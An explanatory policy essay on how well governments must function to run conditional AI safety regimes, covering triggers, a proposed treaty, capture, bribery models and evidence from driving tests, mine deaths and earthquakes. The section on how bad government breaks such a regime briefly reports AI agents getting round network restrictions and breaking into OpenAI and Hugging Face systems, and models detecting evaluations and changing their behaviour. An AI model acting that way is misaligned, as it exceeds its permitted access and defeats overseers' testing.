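# How Good Governments Must Be for a Conditional AI Safety Regime to Succeed

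## What is a conditional AI safety regime, and what must governments do to run one?

A conditional AI safety regime is a set of rules that lets companies keep developing artificial intelligence until a stated danger sign, called the trigger, appears, and then requires them to slow, change or stop the work. The trigger can be a measured capability of an AI model, an event such as a serious accident, or an estimated level of risk. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such rules since 2023, mostly because they worry that developers will build systems that help people make weapons or that nobody can control. The rules have an effect only if a government can run them, so assessing the idea partly depends on assessing what governments can do.

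Something close to a live case arose in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself in 2023. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important computer systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a person gives it only the goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. In tests, Astra had built an attack that escaped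 a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards made the risk low enough for release. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The US government had almost no part in this. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. The administration was still working out how to review models before release, and the firms it had briefed that week did not yet know how long a review would take or who would do it.

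If a conditional regime had been in force, an official with the legal power to halt OpenAI would have received the finding of 7 August. That official would have had to decide quickly whether "cannot rule out" was enough to act on, whether to stop all training or only the release, and what OpenAI would have to show before it could continue. Most of the evidence would have come from OpenAI. Every week of delay would have cost the company money and given its competitors time to catch up.

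OpenAI wanted to sell Astra, and it also set the threshold, ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose when to go ahead. By mid-August it was rewriting the framework too, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may still have got the answer right on its own. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

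### How it differs from disclosure rules and from a ban

A disclosure rule would have changed little in August. Such rules require a developer to publish its safety policy and report serious incidents to the authorities, and California's SB 53 is mostly a rule of this kind. OpenAI published a good deal about Astra anyway. A pure disclosure rule also allows a company to release a model the day after fully reporting that it has a dangerous capability.

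An unconditional ban is at the other end of the spectrum. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every area, and pause advanced AI development. Under a ban, officials must still define what is forbidden and catch anyone who builds it, but they do not have to judge models one at a time or recognise when AI has become dangerous.

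A conditional regime is easier to agree to than a ban and probably harder to run. Most of its political appeal is that developers below the threshold can carry on as before. But officials must continually judge whether developers have crossed it. If they judge badly, or would rather not judge, the stricter rules may never take effect.

### From company pledges to law

The idea started with promises companies made about their own conduct. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that models at each level would need. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment. OpenAI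 published its own framework that December.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, argued for such policies as a compromise. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have immediately paused work on larger models, the hardware for them and better algorithms. It would then have moved forward only in steps whose catastrophic risk was clearly negligible, and he thought the whole sequence might plausibly take decades. He doubted that anyone could build a coalition for this. Some people found the risks far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared more about the United States staying ahead, but he thought all of them could accept that certain conditions would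 justify stopping. He also wrote that company policies would not be enough, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped the pledge. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators intervened. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, argued for the change and now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

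The reasons that Anthropic's people gave suggest that a company will not hold to a pause its rivals can ignore, which is a narrower problem than a failure of if-then rules in general. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence to the contrary. It slowed down for Astra, and in September it chose not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But the first of those delays lasted weeks, and Karnofsky had been thinking of decades. For a pause that long, the rule has to bind every serious competitor, which requires law and, because the competitors are in more than one country, an agreement between states.

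### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) drafts terms for such an agreement, called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The proposal grew out of a 2024 *Time* article by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit to which Scholefield and Barten belong. The treaty has two stages, and only the second can stop anyone.

The first stage is a compute threshold. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training compute is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Officials can also count chips, because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. A developer whose model crosses the threshold comes under supervision, whether or not the model is dangerous.

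Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up to test advanced models, and expect the institutes to keep revising it. In their survey, earlier proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom they cite, would have regulators revise the number as often as every couple of months, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

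Above the threshold, developers face three kinds of audit:

- Model audits test the system for dangerous abilities during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Public examiners see at least part of the model's inner workings, where an ordinary user sees only its answers.
- Security audits check whether an intruder could steal the model or the code behind it.
- Governance audits look at the developer's procedures for handling risk and at its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for whether an organisation really does put safety first.

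Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. The institutes may also require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of American nuclear regulators, who aim to keep the frequency of damage to a reactor's core below one in ten thousand per year.

The institutes then decide whether development can continue, but the wording leaves unclear what happens if they are unsure. One sentence states that they should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which means doubt stops development. But under the next sentence, a pause follows if they determine that the model does pose such a risk, so development continues while they are in doubt. This uncertainty applied to Astra in early August, when nobody had shown that it was too dangerous but nobody could rule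 it out.

Doubt will be common because AI model testing is still immature. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may be harmless too, since a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. He would like tests that policymakers and the public could not easily dispute, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

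The summary of Scholefield and colleagues' proposal describes institutes with authority to pause development, but under the detailed terms the institutes judge the risk and the member states enforce the pause. This division is sensible, since a testing body has no police. The US government would therefore have to order American developers to stop, and the Chinese government would have to do the same for Chinese developers. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both countries. China had no official national institute when they wrote, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models, so a government might have to halt a project of its own. The recommended terms include no procedure for ending a pause.

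### The six tasks

Whatever the design, a government that runs a conditional regime has six things to do.

1. Set the trigger: officials pick a danger sign that shows up before the harm does, and define it so exactly that two honest examiners would agree on whether it has appeared.
2. Measure: public examiners get into the model early and deeply enough to find a dangerous ability without taking the developer's word for it.
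3. Decide to act: a named person or body reaches a decision in days or weeks, on incomplete evidence, and does not hold out for proof that only a disaster could supply.
4. Enforce: the order reaches every developer it should, including the government's friends and its own laboratories, and the work really stops.
5. Keep the rules in force: the regime outlasts elections and lobbying campaigns, and the threshold moves only when the evidence does.
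6. Lift them when it is safe: officials state in advance what would end a pause, and end it when that evidence arrives.

Two American proposals show why the first task matters. Under a bipartisan bill of July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360 reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A draft that Anthropic has reportedly shown to lawmakers would instead limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Astra might well have met the Homeland Security test in August, since that test is about capability, which is what OpenAI found. The Anthropic draft probably would not have let the government act, because no attack was expected. A later trigger protects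 companies from nervous officials but gives those officials less time.

Failing at any one of the first five tasks can be enough to let a dangerous model through. If governments fail at the sixth, a pause may last longer than needed, which deprives people of the technology's benefits, or end too early, which exposes them again to the risk that prompted it.

### What makes a government good at this

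"Good government" can mean several things. The broadest is institutional quality, which is how honestly, competently and predictably public bodies make and apply rules. State capacity is narrower, and means a government's ability to carry out a particular task it has chosen. It varies by task, so a state can be very good at collecting taxes but employ nobody who could examine an AI model. Political will is leaders' willingness to act despite the drawbacks, which is separate from their ability to act.

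Corruption is the use of public office for private gain, from small bribes to favours that firms and political leaders exchange. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. An agency that hires from the industry, depends on it for data and hears mainly from its lawyers can be captured without bribes and without anyone thinking they have done wrong.

These qualities come apart. Take a model like Astra and two imaginary governments.

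In the first, the leaders are alarmed and the voters support them. (In a September 2026 poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults said AI development should pause.) The leaders order the developer to stop, but they have nobody who can tell a training run from ordinary customer traffic in a data centre, so they must rely on the company's word that it has obeyed. This government has the will to act but lacks the capacity. The United States was not far from that position in June 2026, when the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and open access one customer at a time, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The administration clearly wanted to act, but six weeks later it still had no settled process for reviewing a model.

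The second government has capacity but lacks honesty. It has excellent examiners, inspectors on site and the legal power to close a company within hours. Its examiners report that a model exceeds the safety threshold. The developer's owners fund the minister's election campaigns, so the minister sends the finding back for further study, and in the same month shuts down a smaller rival over a weaker result. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American government's power to sanction AI companies already faces few clear limits. Londono is concerned about free expression, but the same lack of limits would also help a minister like this one.

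A conditional AI safety regime might succeed with ordinary governments, meaning ones about as honest and competent as most large states are in everyday regulation. It might need good governments, at the level of the best agencies in well-run countries. Or it might need exceptional governments, at a level hardly any state has sustained for long.

Governments may not have to be very good to run such a regime, because the job is narrow. A few companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, they need large numbers of chips to do it, and a state that is mediocre in general can be excellent at one thing it cares about. Inspection might also partly replace trust. That is the hope behind Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified US–China deal that would delay superintelligence to about 2040.

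However, the work is new and fast-moving, strong financial incentives work against it, and a single lapse could be enough to make the regime fail. Every government whose participation is essential must also meet the standard, so a very good government in Washington does not make up for a poor one in Beijing, or vice versa.

Falling corruption may not be the best sign that such a regime is becoming feasible, even though corruption is the most familiar measure of bad government. Of the two imaginary governments, the one that had to ask the developer whether it had stopped could be entirely free of corruption.

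## How can bad government break such a regime?

Bad government can break a conditional regime at any of its six tasks, and at most of them nobody has to break the law.

The trigger is probably the easiest part of the regime to spoil, because a badly written trigger never goes off and so causes no scandal. Companies know far more than officials about their own models, and officials without expertise may borrow the companies' wording. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that AI laboratories now write their own safety commitments, choose the criteria and revise them alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a promise to halt development if the developer has not specified safeguards for a model with critical abilities, but the developer would not have to show that the safeguards work. If a government copied this clause into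 law, a company could avoid setting off the trigger by describing safeguards in a document.

Measurement fails when the regulator cannot run the tests or interpret the results. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, a problem that full access to a model's inner workings does not fix. Even developers sometimes miss serious problems in their own systems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A public examiner with less access than those engineers would probably have taken longer.

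A leader can undermine the decision by exempting a favoured company or by waiting. In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Brown and Dinç (2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after it, even when Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of the economy and of the bank. Since these governments acted after elections, they evidently had the power to act sooner. A failing bank's accounts also show its losses, which are firmer evidence than an AI regulator would usually have.

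Enforcement can fail because the fine is too small. Suppose delay costs a developer $50 million a day, an illustrative figure. A one-off fine of $10 million then equals less than five hours of delay, and a company that ignores a 30-day halt comes out almost $1.5 billion ahead. The daily figure is plausible. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $140 million a day, although halting one model would not idle all of that compute.

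Elections threaten the fifth task, keeping the rules in force. A halt costs a few companies a great deal, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes this point about safety measures in general. A new government can repeal the rules openly or loosen them in a revision that few people read. Anthropic's company policy shows how quiet loosening can work. GovAI found that the original version let the company relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Officials cannot prevent this by refusing to change anything, because thresholds need regular revision.

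The opposite failure is a halt that never ends because someone gains from it. Running a halt gives an agency staff, money and importance, and Mengesha lists bureaucratic interests alongside companies as a source of capture. Outsiders might help the agency keep the halt going. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies among the interests that AI threatens and that might press a regulator. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post, reports a conversation with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, who argued that politics makes ending a pause virtually impossible. antra argued from incentives and gave no example, but developers who believe a pause would never end have a reason to fight even a short one.

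### Why a trigger is more exposed than a fixed rule

A conditional regime is exposed to pressure because officials must keep judging models, and they know which company each judgement affects. Under a flat ban on training models above a certain amount of compute, officials make the difficult judgement when they set the limit, before anyone knows which company will reach it first. Companies can lobby to raise the limit, but any increase applies to all of them and usually happens in public.

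Under a conditional regime, officials make their most important judgement last, when it concerns a particular company that has already spent the money and may have rivals weeks behind it. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, another forum post, argues that standards that give regulators discretion leave more room for informal influence than fixed rules do.

In principle, a trigger could be as mechanical as a ban. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a level set in advance, while everyone was calm. But people can reasonably dispute whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, in a way they cannot dispute a share price. Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but, as Righetti notes, a pass does not prove danger. A longer laboratory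 trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced early warnings or could not rule out that further tests would show a crossed threshold. The finding about Astra also took this form at first.

An official who wants to delay can truthfully say that the evidence is incomplete. The company also has a reason to keep it incomplete. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly on the grounds that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A government that depends on developers for its evidence has the same problem.

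Uncertainty also makes cooperation between governments harder. Mengesha cites experimental games in which players could pay to help their group avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the danger point was, their contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Two governments deciding whether to halt their own developers would face a similar choice, though governments may not behave like players in a game.

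A fixed rule also has drawbacks, since a compute limit stops harmless models and misses dangerous ones trained with less compute. A conditional regime is meant to avoid those mistakes by relying on judgement.

### The price of an inspector

The standard economic model of a bribed inspector goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. An inspector who accepts a bribe gains *b*. With probability *p*, someone finds out, and the inspector then loses the value of keeping the job, *W*, and pays a penalty, *F*. Someone who cares only about money stays honest as long as

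*p* × (*W* + *F*) ≥ *b*.

Suppose an inspector who takes a bribe has an even chance of getting caught, so *p* = 0.5, and *W* + *F* is $5 million, which is generous for a civil servant. These numbers are illustrative too. The inspector refuses any bribe up to $2.5 million. If delay costs the developer $50 million a day, it loses that much in 72 minutes. A 30-day halt would cost it $1.5 billion, or 600 times the largest bribe the inspector would refuse.

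Better pay can't make up a difference this large. The inspector would refuse a bribe equal to the value of one day's delay only if the job and the penalty together were worth $100 million. Prison raises *F*, but probably not by that much for most people.

The formula assumes that a corrupt inspector who gets caught keeps the bribe. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) uses a version in which the inspector loses it. With the same numbers, the minimum bribe doubles to $5 million, or 2.4 hours of delay. The assumption matters much more when detection is likely. At *p* = 0.95, the inspector would refuse anything up to $95 million if the state confiscates the bribe, but only up to $4.75 million if it does not. So a government gains much more from catching bribes and taking the money back than from raising salaries.

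Becker and Stigler also proposed charging inspectors an entry fee for the job, so that the state could pay them very well without simply handing them a fortune. In Olken's version, an inspector who must resist a $50 million bribe at *p* = 0.5 would pay a $50 million fee and earn it back in wages. Almost nobody qualified to test AI models could pay this. Olken adds that high fees would tempt the state to fire inspectors without cause.

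Corruption can also spread, because corrupt colleagues are less likely to report each other. To show this, Olken makes the simple assumption that the chance of getting caught equals the share of officials who are honest. Suppose again that the state confiscates the bribe and that an inspector has $5 million to lose. If bribes are also $5 million, taking one pays only when more than half of the other officials are corrupt. If bribes are $50 million, it pays when more than about 9% are. An agency that stays honest while it handles minor cases could therefore become corrupt quite suddenly when it faces a decision worth billions.

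The model covers how large a bribe an inspector would accept, but not whether a developer would offer one. Large companies have a lot to lose from a bribery conviction, and many inspectors would refuse on principle. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, find that penalising bribery can help even when it does not stop it, because the expected penalty makes breaking the rule more expensive for the offender. Raising the fine for the original offence may not work as well, since offenders can avoid it by paying a smaller bribe. Inspectors also adapt. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, found that corruption responds to incentives but that the effects of reforms often fade.

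### Three inspectors and one minister

Using several inspectors protects against corruption better than raising one inspector's pay. Suppose three inspectors work independently, each has a 20% chance of being corruptible, and any one can stop development. A dangerous model gets through only if all three fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same arrangement at rocket launches, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

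The 0.8% is the chance that all three inspectors are corrupt, assuming each is corrupted independently. If they decide by majority vote, two corrupt inspectors are enough, and the risk rises to 10.4%. Now suppose all three must be corrupt, but there is a 5% chance that something corrupts them together, perhaps because they all hope for jobs at the same company. The risk is then about 5.8%, seven times the original 0.8%.

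If one official can overrule the inspectors, the risk returns to just above that official's own 20%. It is 20.6% because an honest official will still be misled in the rare cases when all three inspectors lie. Most governments would want such an official, for a respectable reason. If each inspector wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time, three inspectors who each hold a veto will stop 27% of safe models. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Letting an official overrule the inspectors is an obvious way to relax standards, but it gives up nearly all the protection the extra inspectors provided.

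### Capture without bribes

Instead of money, a developer could offer an inspector a well-paid job in two years' time, or merely be the sort of company that hires former regulators. In the bribery model, *b* is then the value of the future job, and *F* and *p* are both close to zero if the arrangement is legal, so an inspector who cares only about money would have almost no reason to refuse.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for influence of this kind in American AI policy. They count industry influence as capture only when the resulting policy goes against the public interest. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five with academics or researchers; six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation; and four with European and British policy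 experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which risks and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings |
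| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money or computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models, or release flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to the companies' engineers or want to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage or co-host events with news outlets |

Agenda-setting matters most for the trigger. Several interviewees thought that voluntary commitments, including Anthropic's scaling policy, had in effect set the terms for later regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Information management affects the measuring stage, since even an honest and skilled examiner can reach the wrong conclusion if given only selected results.

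Most of the interviewees who discussed the content of rules feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the kind of capture that economists first described. The interviewees said less about enforcement, probably because no government they discussed was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Some expected officials to move into industry more often once enforcement began, since companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

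Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The counts are limited evidence because the interviewees were not a random sample. Each one also saw a list of possible channels before being asked which mattered, so the answers partly reflect the list. The researchers left out bribes as less relevant to the United States, so the study cannot show whether bribery is rare.

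*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of capture and finds 249 instances in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were claims that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation, and evasion or disputed readings of existing law. These findings show that journalists often reported such conduct, though a company can sincerely believe that a rule is excessive. They are weaker evidence that the conduct changed what governments did.

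### Dishonesty, incompetence and lack of will

If a dangerous model goes ahead when the law required a halt, the failure looks the same from outside whether the examiners lied, missed the danger, or reported it to a minister who did nothing. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong one can make things worse.

If the examiners lied, the government needs to get better at catching them, confiscate what they gained, and use other inspectors whom the same company cannot influence. Extra money and expertise would not help, because a dishonest agency would only use them to work out more precisely what a favourable finding is worth.

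If the examiners missed the danger, the agency needs skilled staff, earlier access to models and enough computing power to run its own tests. A campaign against corruption won't make examiners more capable, and it may do some harm if they become afraid to record doubts that could later look like negligence.

If the minister did nothing, better evidence may not help much, but removing the option of quietly waiting might. Since 1991, American law has required bank regulators to act promptly when a bank runs short of capital, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*. An equivalent for AI would halt development by default when examiners report a danger, and let it resume only if a named official signs for it. That would help with a timid minister, though one who owes the company a favour might sign anyway.

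Investigators need records to tell these cases apart afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations write down, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. If the file on a dangerous model contains no warning, the examiners either missed the problem or hid it. If it contains a warning and a minister's signature, investigators know to look into the minister, but they would still need the party's accounts and the minister's later employment history to tell whether the minister was timid or doing someone a favour.

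Some remedies also work against each other. The quickest way to make an agency competent is to hire people from AI companies, but they bring friendships in the industry, its habits of thought and perhaps hopes of going back. Wei and colleagues want stricter limits on moving between government and industry, but accept that governments also need top technical talent. A five-year ban on industry jobs after leaving the agency would make examiners harder to tempt, but it would also put off many of the people who know how to run the tests.

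## Does corruption make safety rules fail in practice?

Corruption weakens safety rules in practice, and seems to do the most damage to rules that are hard to check. The evidence comes from driving tests, workplace inspections and building codes, because there is no conditional AI regime to study yet. Only the driving-test study is a randomised experiment. The others compare firms or countries that also differ in ways besides corruption.

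### Which rules a bribe can bend

In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) followed 822 people in Delhi who wanted a driving licence and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay, for getting the full licence within 31 days of the learner's licence, one day more than the legal minimum wait. Another got free driving lessons straight away, and a comparison group got neither.

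People who obtained a licence then took a surprise driving test. The examiners came from a private driving school and did not know which group anyone belonged to. They failed people who knew too little about a car to be taken safely on the road. Among licence holders, 69% of the bonus group failed, as did 61% of the comparison group and 11% of the lesson group.

Only seven people bribed an official directly. About three quarters of those who got a licence hired an agent, a middleman who dealt with the licensing office for them. Just 12% of the agents' clients took the official driving test, compared with 94% of people who applied alone, and the clients were 38 percentage points more likely to fail the surprise test. About a third of those who applied alone failed the official test or gave up and hired an agent, regardless of how well they drove. Bertrand and colleagues think officials failed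 people arbitrarily to push them towards agents, who passed some of the money on to the officials.

To find out what agents could arrange, the researchers sent actors to 224 of them with different problems.

| The actor's problem | Agents who said they could get the licence |
|---|---|
| Could not drive | 100% |
| Had no proof of age | 80% |
| Had no proof of address | 50% |
| Needed the licence in under 30 days | 8% |
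| Could not come back to the office | 5% |

Being unable to drive added only about 60 rupees to the price of a driver's license, which was roughly 1,300 rupees. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials bend the rules that their superiors cannot easily check. A superior who reads an applicant's file can see that a document is missing, but not whether the applicant can drive.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no honest licensing office for comparison. It shows how a corrupt office treated people who were in a hurry or had learned to drive, but not how many bad drivers an honest office would have stopped. Applicants also chose whether to hire an agent, and those who could not drive had more reason to. The difference in failure rates between the bonus and comparison groups was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment recruited only men and did not measure accidents.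 In the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), people who had lessons were more likely than the comparison group to get a licence, so driving skill may have helped.

Olken and Barron (2009) found a similar failure at truck weigh stations in Aceh, Indonesia, where 42% of trucks were more than 50% over the legal weight. Almost every driver paid a bribe, and virtually none got an official ticket. Drivers had little reason to carry less, because even those within the limit had to pay and heavier trucks paid only slightly more.

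### Political connections and worker deaths

Large companies may not need to bribe anyone if they employ people whom inspectors are reluctant to offend. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied about 275 publicly listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction between 2008 and 2013. It counted a company as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government.

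They collected records of 1,332 worker deaths from company reports, government data and newspapers. After they adjusted for size, industry, province, state ownership and other differences, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times that at unconnected ones. Unconnected companies averaged 2.4 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and connected companies had about five more.

Fisman and Wang also compared death rates within the same company before and after connected executives arrived or left. Rates were higher in the years when a company had a connected executive, by about as much as in the comparison between companies. This makes it less likely that connected companies had higher death rates simply because they did more dangerous work.

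However, accidents also caused departures. Of companies with a connected executive, 64% still had one the following year if no workers had died, compared with 45% after a fatal accident. Accidents are therefore unusually common in the years just before a departure, so deaths would appear to fall afterwards even if the executive had made no difference. The comparison between companies avoids this problem, but those companies may differ in unmeasured ways. The departing executives did not suffer much, since 19 of the 26 who left after fatal accidents took senior jobs at other companies.

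The effect of connections seemed to depend on whether anyone had died. Among companies that gained or lost a connection during the study, newspapers reported major safety violations in 4.6% of cases where a company was unconnected and had no deaths that year, and in none where it was connected and had no deaths. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% for both. Inspectors apparently left connected companies alone until there was a fatal accident, and then treated them like the others. The evidence is thin, because companies did not have to disclose violations and the gap in years without deaths could be chance (*p* = 0.11).

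Provinces that began denying promotion to officials who missed safety targets provide better evidence that officials' choices mattered. After those rules took effect, death rates fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at unconnected ones. The provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so something else may have contributed to the decline. Connected companies also began to receive fewer pollution fines than others. Fisman and Wang think these companies had started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules.

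The researchers observed no bribes, so the study's results may reflect regulatory capture as much as corruption. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an early draft, Fisman and Wang (2013) estimated that the death rate at connected companies was five times the rate elsewhere, about twice the later estimate.

### Earthquake deaths across countries

Comparisons between whole countries give weaker evidence. In January 2010, a magnitude 7 earthquake killed at least tens of thousands of people in Haiti, and later that year another of the same magnitude killed nobody in New Zealand. Haiti was more corrupt, but it was also far poorer, and poor countries build worse houses even when their inspectors are honest.

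Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, tried to separate the effects of corruption and poverty. They estimated how much corruption to expect in each country given its average income, then compared that estimate with the country's score on an index of perceived corruption. About 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 were in countries more corrupt than their income would predict.

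This is still a correlation, because the analysis adjusted corruption for income but did not adjust deaths for income. Haiti is both very poor and more corrupt than its income predicts, so its deaths count towards the 83% whether poverty or corruption caused them. The figure is also a share of all deaths, with no adjustment for how many people live near a fault. If about 83% of the people at risk lived in countries that were more corrupt than their income predicts, corruption might have made no difference. A few huge earthquakes also account for many of the deaths.

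Ambraseys and Bilham accept that their result does not separate the effects of corruption from those of poverty and has no predictive value. They also had to assume that corruption before 1995, when the index began, was much the same as afterwards, because a building's strength depends on how honest the builders and inspectors were when it went up, which may be decades before the earthquake. Even so, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Death by Corruption* (2015) called their article the best evidence of a link between corruption and earthquake deaths, since earlier reports had relied on anecdotes.

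### A huge bribe that did little measurable harm

Corruption does not always defeat the purpose of a rule. Olken describes Sandip Sukhtankar's 2013 study of how India sold the right to use radio frequencies for mobile phones. The government sold licences at fixed prices instead of auctioning them, so the minister in charge could influence who got one. In September 2007 the ministry gave companies until 1 October to apply, then retroactively changed the deadline to 25 September and disqualified everyone who had applied after that. The following January it announced at 2:45 one afternoon that the successful companies had to pay between 3:30 and 4:30 that day. Companies with advance warning could have the money ready. The minister was accused of taking more than $1 billion in bribes.

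Sukhtankar compared parts of India where suspect companies had won more of the licences with parts where they had won fewer. He found little difference in the price or quality of phone service, though Olken warns that these areas' phone markets may have been developing differently anyway.

A framework by Banerjee, Hanna and Mullainathan, which Olken also presents, helps explain why corruption did more harm in Delhi's driving tests. They ask whether the people willing to pay the most for a permit are the people who ought to have it. With a road-building contract, the highest briber is often the right choice, because the most efficient builder makes the most profit and can afford the largest bribe. Something similar may be true of phone licences. But with driving licences, the people who gain most from avoiding the test are those who cannot drive.

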